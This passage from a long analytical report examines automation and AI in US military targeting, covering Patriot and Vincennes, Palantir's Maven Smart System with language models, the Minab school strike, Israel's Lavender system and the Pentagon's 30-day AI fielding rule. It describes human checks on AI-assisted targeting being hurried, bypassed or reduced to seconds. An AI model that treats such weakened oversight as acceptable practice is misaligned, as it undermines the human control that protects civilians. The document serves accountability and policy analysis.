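Operational tests, in which soldiers use a system in realistic conditions, had also shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley, software upgrades never fully solved the problem, and the test findings did not reach training courses or operating procedures. Developers assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes but never tested this. When a test showed that operators struggled, officials tended to call it a training issue to be handled later, but it mostly went unaddressed.

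Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defense. The Army Research Laboratory published a version of it as *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). One of the Army's investigators told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley is the only source for that remark, but the test results and the RAF inquiry are consistent with it. Hawley also faults the Army's own human-factors specialists, who never raised the alarm in two decades of reports on Patriot.

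Training added to the problem. Hawley writes that Patriot's culture stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews practiced fixed drills and earned certification by completing them. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's team to investigate, described the operators' job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

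Ding puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software than on the crews, who had so little time and information that Ding doubts better ones would have made much difference. Contractors wrote Patriot's software to fixed requirements, and soldiers tried it only when it was nearly finished. That process explains the faults that survived testing better than it explains the loss of the Tornado. Earlier advice from users might have narrowed the criteria for classifying a target as a missile, but it would not have repaired the aircraft's IFF or supplied the battery's missing radios. The RAF board found that a short delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft, which suggests that training could also have helped, even with one minute to decide.

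### USS Vincennes: the opposite error

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. Data from Aegis, the ship's advanced system for tracking and classifying aircraft, correctly showed the airliner climbing. But the crew reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter would, and fired about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar.

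Navy and congressional investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment," in which people who expect an attack misread evidence that does not fit. Ding counters that the display made the mistake easy to make. It did not show whether an aircraft was rising or falling, so during a fight operators had to compare altitude readings from different times in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this, but he lost the argument.

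Another reconstruction suggests that Aegis changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a Navy plane landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Either way, the crew did not knowingly overrule the computer, so Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable. It does show that people can misunderstand a situation even when the system's data are accurate.

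Telling a crew to trust the computer might have saved the airliner, but it helped to destroy the Tornado. Requiring a person to approve every shot protects friendly aircraft, but Hawley accepts that it could overwhelm operators in a mass missile attack. Neither problem shows up in the software's accuracy score or the crew's drill scores. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley therefore proposes that the Army test a system and estimate its cost together with its crew and the organization around it.

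The Army found this hard even after 2003. When it tested a major Patriot software upgrade in 2006, the crews were badly prepared, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too frequent. Testers rewrote parts of the test to work around the crews' weaknesses, and Hawley's team came under enormous pressure to support the upgrade's release. Army rules required program managers to submit a plan for fixing faulty equipment but didn't require any command to submit one for fixing faulty training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred whenever a test departed from its script.

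The Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s returning from Yemen for anti-ship missiles. Task & Purpose reports that the cruiser shot one down, though the crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew of the other felt their jet shake as a missile passed.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

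In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) use Patriot as a warning about the language models the Pentagon now fields. They cite the Defense Science Board as finding that operators had no way to question their sensor data. In its public summary, the board is milder, criticizing a largely automatic protocol, displays and software poorly suited to the war, and the training of operators to trust the system.

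Kane and Chaudhry also point out that Patriot was a mature, narrow system that had been tested for decades, while language models are neither mature nor narrow. This makes the warning stronger in one respect, since decades of testing did not prevent Patriot's failures. Patriot's faults were also easier to trace. It followed written rules, so investigators could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones, whereas a language model has no such list of criteria to correct.

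The comparison is weaker in other respects. Patriot crews had a minute or less to decide and controlled the weapon themselves. Staff who use a language model to plan strikes may have hours, can check its sources, and pass their work to other people before anyone fires. Their situation becomes more like that of the Patriot crews when commanders demand targets faster than staff can check them, or when everyone who receives their work relies on the same model's output.

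## Maven Smart System: from image recognition to a command system

Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform through which American targeting staffs use language models, grew out of a 2017 project to label objects in drone video. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, some of whom planned strikes with it while others tracked supplies or worked on budgets. Its uses changed several times in those nine years, whereas by 2003 the Army had used Patriot for the same narrow job for almost two decades.

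### From drone video to rocket launchers

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team under Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, to search the footage with software. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Cukor then took a bigger idea to Palantir. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about Manson's book on the project, describes the idea as a kind of Google Earth for war. An officer would click a white dot on a digital map, take its coordinates and attack it.

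The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina that deploys at short notice, became the main test unit. In a test in the summer of 2020, software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), acknowledges that the corps' first experiment that August did not go especially well.

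The corps continued this work in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes in detail. Developers delivered new software every 90 days. Soldiers tried it in simulations and later with live fire against practice targets. Company engineers worked beside them, and a separate contractor tested the software continuously. The commanding general judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets, not by whether the software was on schedule. When operators noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate, they switched it off.

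This is much closer to the RAF's trials at Biggin Hill than to Future Combat Systems. The same people practiced the same task repeatedly, and the Army could still do the job without the software.

In 2022, the corps sent people to Europe, where they used the system to help find Russian forces in Ukraine. That year the Pentagon also divided the project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery, took over image recognition, and the Pentagon's AI office was to handle the rest. Demarest (2022) reports in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that a late budget delayed the move.

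In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for what it still called a prototype (Thropp, 2024, *Palantir Books $480M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Prototype*). A year later the system had more than 20,000 users. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a program of record, with a permanent place in the budget, by the end of September. A license covering the whole Marine Corps took effect on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

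Officials have given conflicting counts of Maven's users. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven had over 50,000 users and that the number had quadrupled during the war with Iran (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). They may have been counting different things, such as accounts and active users. By either count, the system spread much faster in 2026 than it had during the years of exercises.

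### What the system does

Maven users start with a map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

The user can then select a target and see which aircraft or launchers could strike it, compared by distance, fuel and time. The system passes the strike request up the chain of command. Once someone with authority approves it, the system sends the order to the unit that will fire, and later stores the damage assessment. Stanley said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

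Language models came later, through a partnership with Anthropic that Palantir announced in November 2024. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes tools that analyze uploaded documents, answer questions in ordinary language, and let users build their own assistants. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends.

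Accounts differ on how large a role the models play in choosing targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritize the first 1,000 or so targets in Iran. Manson says the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in images. Both could be right if "generate" means assembling a target file from information that other software and people had already collected. In that case, the models would have had little influence on what the sensors detected but would perhaps have strongly influenced which detections an officer looked at first.

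### Twenty people and two thousand

The most frequently repeated figure about Maven comes from Probasco's 2024 paper. Probasco reported that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the more than 2,000 people in the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell handled targets that might soon move, and many people consider it the most efficient in American history.

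Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The paper compares the size of the two staffs but does not define the performance they had in common, which could be the number of targets, the time spent on each, or both. The paper leaves out operational details because the military still uses the system.

The comparison favors Maven because the corps was shooting at practice targets in an exercise, while the 2003 cell faced a real enemy and could kill the wrong people. Satellites, communications and ordinary software had also improved for 20 years, so AI accounts for only part of the saving. To isolate Maven's contribution, the Army would have to give the same task to two present-day staffs, one with Maven and one with the best other tools. The paper reports no such trial, and no count of errors for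 either the corps or the 2003 cell.

Later accounts disagree on the date of the result, with CSIS placing it in exercises in 2023 and 2024 and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco placing it in 2022. They also go beyond the original result by describing it as a success in deliberate, or planned, targeting, although the original comparison was with a cell for fleeting targets. The reduction in staff was probably still large, because even if the true ratio was 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, 20 people would be doing the work of 200.

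Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the Army's more ambitious goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, compared with about a minute for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

### Correct 60% of the time

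Maven's best-known accuracy figures also come from the XVIII Airborne Corps. In 2024 evaluations, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They do not say what the objects were, how many images the evaluations used or how long the analysts had.

A single percentage also does not distinguish between two kinds of error. If the software overlooks a missile launcher, the launcher survives. If it labels a farm truck as a launcher, the people in the truck may die unless an analyst catches the mistake. The figures do not show how often each error occurred, or how well analysts did when they used the software, as the Army intends them to.

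Software that is less accurate than human analysts can still be useful because it can search many more images. Suppose a day's satellite images contain 1,000 enemy vehicles, and analysts have time to look at a tenth of the images. If they spot 84% of the vehicles in those images, they will find about 84. Software that searches all the images and spots 60% of the vehicles will find 600, though it may also mark thousands of harmless objects that someone has to reject.

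Accuracy depends heavily on the setting. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. In Ukraine the software performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

The team in Europe quickly gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using images of the long column of tanks on the road to Kyiv. The software then began to detect objects. This is good evidence that image recognition can improve during a war. But a single algorithm may need 10,000 labeled images, so the software is likely to be at its worst in the first days of a war in a new place, when a commander may want it most.

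Kane and Chaudhry know of no newer published figure. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI is often more accurate than any analyst alone, and CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven's performance has improved dramatically, but neither gives a number. Image recognition in general has improved since 2024, so Maven's probably has too. The corps could check by repeating its evaluation and publishing the result.

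### Thirty-eight days in Iran

The war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began at the end of February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. Manson recalled that the total after ten days was around 6,000. If that is right, the rate fell from about 600 a day in the first ten days to about 250 a day over the next 28.

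These output figures are the firmest public numbers on Maven's use in the war, but they do not show how much of the output was due to Maven. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before the system existed, whereas Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion. The total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how many targets planners had prepared before the war.

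The evidence on speed is weaker. Stanley's written statement says that Maven and a related data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". On the next page, it says the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. Both claims may be true if they describe different steps, since software can merge two records in seconds while a legal review takes much longer. But Stanley does not say which steps the figures describe, how many cases they are based on, or whether they are averages or best cases.

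Maven could apparently handle many more targets than US forces struck. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. During the campaign, US forces struck an average of about 340 a day. If these figures are comparable, something other than Maven limited the number of strikes for most of the war, perhaps aircraft, munitions or the people who had to approve strikes.

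In September, Stanley questioned whether the supply chain could sustain such a campaign for months or years. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Stanley also said the war had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks.

Manson's reporting suggests that staff were losing the ability to verify what the system gave them. In principle, commanders could have used the hours that the software saved to have a second analyst examine each target.

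The Pentagon has published no figure for Maven's accuracy in Iran. A tally of targets struck does not separate mistaken strikes, such as the one on a school in Minab, from correct ones. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody, even inside the program, knows how many of Maven's identifications were correct. Outsiders cannot be sure of that, because the Pentagon may have classified assessments.

Outsiders may now find it harder to learn more. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged Stanley's office, now the Super Intelligence Office, to give the public the kind of information it used to provide.

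### Why users want it

The old way of working had serious faults. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Cukor said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

Some soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps doubted at first that AI would work for artillery, but Probasco reports that experience changed their minds. Probasco had unusually good access to the corps but relied mainly on interviews with people who had built or used the system, so the paper may give too little weight to those who remained unconvinced. The later surge in requests for accounts is some evidence that users like Maven, although senior leaders were also pressing their commands to adopt AI.

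CSET's case is partly about preventing errors. Planners of air strikes still do much of their work in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, and different headquarters often have different versions. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, somebody with last night's copy may still plan to bomb it. A shared, current list would remove that danger. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also point to NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures.

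They also see a chance to make air power more responsive. The standard cycle for planning air strikes dates from the Vietnam War and takes 72 hours. One of them saw it frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whenever a few dozen existing targets became urgent. Software could quickly work out how moving one aircraft would affect tankers, escorts and radio frequencies across the plan. They would still leave the choice of weapons and the detailed planning of each mission to experienced people.

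A shared list can make mistakes harder to notice. When two offices keep separate records, a disagreement between them can alert someone to a mistake, but if everyone uses the same record, they all see the same error and appear to agree. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that users may check less because they assume the system has already cross-checked everything. A shared list is therefore safer only if somebody regularly compares its entries with fresh evidence.

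### What Maven replaced and what remains

By Stanley's count, Maven has replaced six to ten older systems, which Edwards reports were tools for analyzing military data. According to Stanley's written statement from May, for example, European Command built a version of Maven to replace its common operational picture, the shared display of where forces are.

If Maven failed, the military could still fire artillery and send aircraft their orders, because some older systems remain. The Army and Marine Corps still control their artillery with a separate program, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which receives target assignments and orders from Maven. The Air Force still produces its daily flying orders with software it has used for decades, and its planners still have spreadsheets.

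The work that comes before those orders would be harder to replace. Staff would again have to gather reports from many sources, match them and rank the targets, which used to take a great many people. The public record does not show that the military has cut its targeting staffs from thousands to dozens. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI to free people for other roles, and warn that pressure to reduce staff could leave a force less resilient if the software fails.

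Even if a headquarters kept its old software, it could lose the officers who knew how to use it to build a target list, much as the British army lost its skill in combined-arms warfare between the world wars.

As Maven takes on more jobs, an outage would disrupt more work at once. DefenseScoop reports that the Marine Corps has mandated a new app for situation reports, which will run in Maven. Several headquarters led by three- and four-star officers already brief from Maven's screens instead of slides. If the system went down, such a headquarters could lose its map, reports and target list at the same time.

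### Losing the model, the vendor or the network

Losing a language model would probably do the least harm. Image recognition, the map and the approval process existed before Claude was added, and the Pentagon has replaced Claude after its dispute with Anthropic. If the figures GZERO Media reports are right, Maven could process 1,000 targets a day without a language model, still about three times the average rate of strikes in Iran. However, staff who relied on the model's summaries would have more to read and might be out of practice.

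Palantir would be harder to replace than Anthropic, because its software joins the data, the display and the approval process. During the exercises, the project sometimes had two companies developing the interface and two providing cloud computing, so it could drop one that did poorly. Palantir later became the main supplier of both the interface and the workflow software. One person told Manson that "eventually you've just got to pick a horse and ride it." That is a fair argument for a system that is valuable because everyone uses it, but relying mainly on one supplier gives Palantir great power over price, and the Pentagon has no obvious substitute. CSIS mentions another battle management platform, the Joint Fires Network, but describes it as a complement to Maven.

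An enemy can attack the network directly. Early in the war, Iranian drones and missiles hit commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Stanley told Congress about the attacks but did not say whether Maven used those centers or lost any service.

The Pentagon has responded with a plan called AI Arsenal, which includes large government data centers, regional ones, and containers of up to one megawatt that could analyze drone footage near the front even when completely cut off. In May, Stanley's office was already installing smaller Maven-linked equipment with units in the Middle East. But in September, Harper reports, Mazol called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, and the funding request for AI Arsenal was still before Congress.

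The Iran campaign provides little evidence of how well Maven would work against an enemy that could do more damage to its networks. US planners have worried for years that China would attack the satellites American forces depend on.

A headquarters could test how much it depends on Maven by switching the system off for a day during an exercise and counting how many targets its staff could still identify, vet and pass on. Stanley's statement to Congress mentions no such exercise. Even if one headquarters tried it, the others might not hear about the result. In April 2025 GAO reported that the Pentagon had limited awareness of the lessons from its experiments with joint command and control, the larger effort that now includes Maven.

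## The Minab school strike and the review of targets at speed

On the morning of February 28, 2026, in the first hours of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. About 120 children died. The building had once belonged to a neighboring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and the main American target database still listed it as a military site. US forces were using Maven to plan more strikes in a day than ever before, so the strike raised the question of whether faster targeting had weakened the checks on targets.

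### What hit the school

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, according to AP (2026), which reconstructed the day from video, satellite images and interviews. Teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, but many families had half an hour or less to do so. The provincial governor put the strike on the school at about 10:45, but a later time is more likely. A teacher who survived said it came at 11:16, and a father said he reached the school at about 11:20, just before the first explosion.

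At least two missiles hit the school and the pharmacy beside it, according to Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths (Airwars, 2026), while other accounts give three. After the first explosion, the principal moved some pupils to a prayer room, and the next missile hit that area. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* found that guided weapons also struck 12 structures in the adjacent IRGC compound.

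The evidence suggests that the United States was responsible for the strike, although President Trump said in June that he did not think so. In the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), eight munitions experts said that a video appeared to show an American-made Tomahawk hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A preliminary US assessment also found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026).

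AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded the school was the intended point of impact. The Post's sources said the building was on an approved target list. The missiles therefore probably went where planners sent them, and the mistake was in what the planners believed about the building.

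### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 152 to 182. Iranian state media soon settled on 168. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives 182, the sum of the 168 children and 14 adults in another state media report. That sum probably counts the adults twice, because in PBS's *At Iranian school devastated by airstrike*, Iranian authorities give 168 as the total and say 120 of the dead were pupils.

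In April the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The UN mission also counts at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Sky identified 152 victims, including the same numbers of pupils and teachers.

Airwars has since identified 157 people by name, 123 children and 34 adults. Its list includes three more children than the prosecutor's but omits the driver, whose name it could not find, and apparently the fetus, so its total is one higher. The best estimate is therefore 156 or 157 dead, although Airwars does not rule out as many as 168.

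### How the old entry survived

Satellite images showed the building's new use. Walls had separated it from the base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website and years of online activity.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the Pentagon's target database. Every location in it has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. For Minab, the responsible agency was probably either DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

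One analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

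The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it was taken in about 2019, when the walls, entrances and play area were already there. The age of the imagery alone therefore does not explain the mistake. To catch it, someone would have had to compare the imagery with earlier pictures, or examine it without assuming that the label was right.

### The checks that should have caught it

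Several checks stood between the database entry and the missile:

- **Warnings about old intelligence.** Three sources told CNN that databases warned users when information about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
- **Vetting.** Commanders do not have to ask intelligence agencies to vet a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war. Whether it requested formal vetting is unclear. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign.
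- **The no-strike list.** The school should have been on the Pentagon's list of protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the list was known to be out of date, and that the center stopped updating it after Defense Secretary Hegseth cut its staff.
- **The last look.** Reviewers normally recheck a target 24 to 48 hours before a strike, as Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare images from different dates. Nobody has said publicly whether they did so for Minab.
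- **Legal review and approval.** Military lawyers review targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them. The public does not know who approved this one.

These checks were less independent than they look. If a file describes an IRGC facility, neither the lawyer who reads it nor the commander who reads it next has much reason to object. Only a check that used other information, such as a recent image, the 2019 note or the school's website, was likely to expose the mistake.

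The staff cuts removed one chance of catching the error but did not cause it. The database had been wrong for about a decade by 2026, and the no-strike list was outdated before Hegseth took office. If CNN's sources are right, the bypassed warnings are more damning than the cuts, because commanders would have known that some of their information was unreliable.

### What part AI played

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials who knew the findings of the Pentagon's unreleased review. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes the findings as a chain of failures that included old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

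Others see no specific AI error. Officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably "human error in wartime", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target lists over many years. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

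AI probably did not discover the target. The compound was a fixed site in Iran, and the United States had planned for a war there for decades. A former senior defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. But the Arms Control Association describes the school as part of an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately. Both accounts could be true, because Maven suggested and ranked targets and supplied their coordinates before the war, and it could have built a new list from old entries.

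Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The argument holds for software set up to make those checks, but not for a language model that only summarizes the database entry.

The better argument against Maven concerns the pace it made possible. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the campaign, older targets may not have been vetted again. This is plausible, but nobody has published how long anyone spent on the Minab file. An inaccurate target record can also lead to disaster without any AI, as one did in Belgrade in 1999.

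The legal question depends much less on the software. The UN mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack that resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target, according to *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026). Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case, and the State Department rejected the mission's report altogether. Lawfare points out that failing to keep no-strike lists current could itself break the law of war, even if the attack was a mistake. In November the legal scholars Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum examined the strike under the law of war in two articles, Just Security's *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) and *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, which covers American accountability.

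### The unpublished review

On March 10 a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. An officer from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April, but Central Command kept them for further examination. The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). After an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

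The delay also affects what the military itself can learn. By early July, Central Command had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official told CNN the independent investigation was meant to replace it. But CNN's other sources said only a few officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while commanders were still ordering strikes.

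### Minutes per target

With a fixed number of reviewers, a faster campaign leaves less time to check each target. If 20 reviewers are on duty at every hour of the day, they have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes of review time per day in total. The two higher rates in the table are Maven's reported daily capacity without and with language models.

| Targets per day | Reviewer time per target | If two people check each target separately |
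|---|---|---|
| 340 (average strikes per day in Iran) | 85 minutes | 42 minutes each |
| 1,000 | 28.8 minutes | 14.4 minutes each |
| 5,000 | 5.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes each |

The number of reviewers is an assumption based on the 20-person staff in the XVIII Airborne Corps' exercises. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes about 60 people in three shifts. If there were only 20 people in total, each working 12 hours a day, every figure in the table would be half as large.

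A proper check of a building would start with the date when someone last verified its entry. The reviewer would then compare a recent image with older ones, search other intelligence databases for conflicting notes, and look at maps, websites and business listings, some in Persian. The reviewer would also check the no-strike list and the neighboring buildings. A second person should then try to disprove the conclusion.

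If all this takes one hour of work, which is also an assumption, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would require about 42 people on duty at all times, or roughly 125 across three shifts. Reviewing 5,000 a day would require about 625, less than a third of the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell. The military could therefore staff a careful review by assigning some of the people Maven frees up to check targets. Finding trained people may be harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early days, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that even in 2017 there was hardly anyone to fill the jobs.

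The calculation applies to targets that staff find and review on the same day, but the Minab compound had probably been on file for years, so the calculation alone does not explain the strike. If 20 reviewers had been on duty at all times and had reviewed 1,000 targets over the 30 days before the war, they would have had more than 14 hours for each one. Planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, which left less time for the others, but time pressure is a weaker excuse for an attacker who chooses when the war begins.

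### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of hurried review comes from Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that rated how likely each person was to be a militant. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

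The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone it listed. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex will catch few of these errors, since most of the people wrongly listed could also be men.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. This requirement conflicts less with the officers' accounts than it seems to, because analysts can be required to examine each target without having enough time to do so. The officers spoke anonymously and the military has published no review records, so outsiders cannot tell how common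 20-second checks were.

Later reporting focused more on the limits that commanders set. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. Abraham's sources had also said that the number of names depended on how high a rating the army required. The software produced the ratings, but people decided how much error and how many deaths to accept, so more accurate software would not have changed the limit of 20.

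Israeli officers reportedly knew that Lavender had a 10% error rate and used it anyway, whereas no public evidence suggests that anyone who approved the Minab strike knew the building was a school. In both cases, human approval added little new information. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

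### Central Command's answer: more AI

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for rechecking planned targets before a strike.

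These changes address the actual failure. Software can search thousands of entries for an old verification date, a new wall or a school's website much faster than people can, and it could have given an analyst good reason to question the Minab entry. This is an argument for adopting AI quickly, since a military that rejected such tools would have to rely on the manual process that missed the school for years.

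But their value depends on how often the software misses a protected site and how often it raises a false alarm, and Central Command has published neither rate. If it wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 targets a day, reviewers would have 100 extra cases to resolve each day, and commanders in a hurry might bypass these warnings as they reportedly bypassed the earlier ones. Central Command could measure the misses by running the system on old records of buildings now known to be schools or clinics and counting how many it misses.

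Maven also cannot correct the Pentagon's main target database. When it finds a wrong entry, a person still has to get that entry changed, and that step failed after the analyst noticed the school in 2019.

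## The 2026 US rule to field new AI models within 30 days

On January 9, 2026, seven weeks before the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" force. In his strategy, he told the Pentagon's AI office to make it possible to give military users the newest frontier models within 30 days of public release. The previous May, he had cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half. The Pentagon was therefore preparing to adopt new models much faster, with fewer people to check how well they worked.

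### What the strategy requires

The Department of War told its AI office to agree with vendors on a delivery schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days. The rule does not require anyone to use a new model by then, and it does not mention targeting. But Hegseth made the schedule a primary criterion for buying models and wanted rapid updates at every level of command. He allowed no extra time for dangerous uses, so the same deadline applies to payroll and targeting.

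Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The barriers he listed include testing and certification, as well as contracting and hiring. In a speech at SpaceX's site in Texas, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

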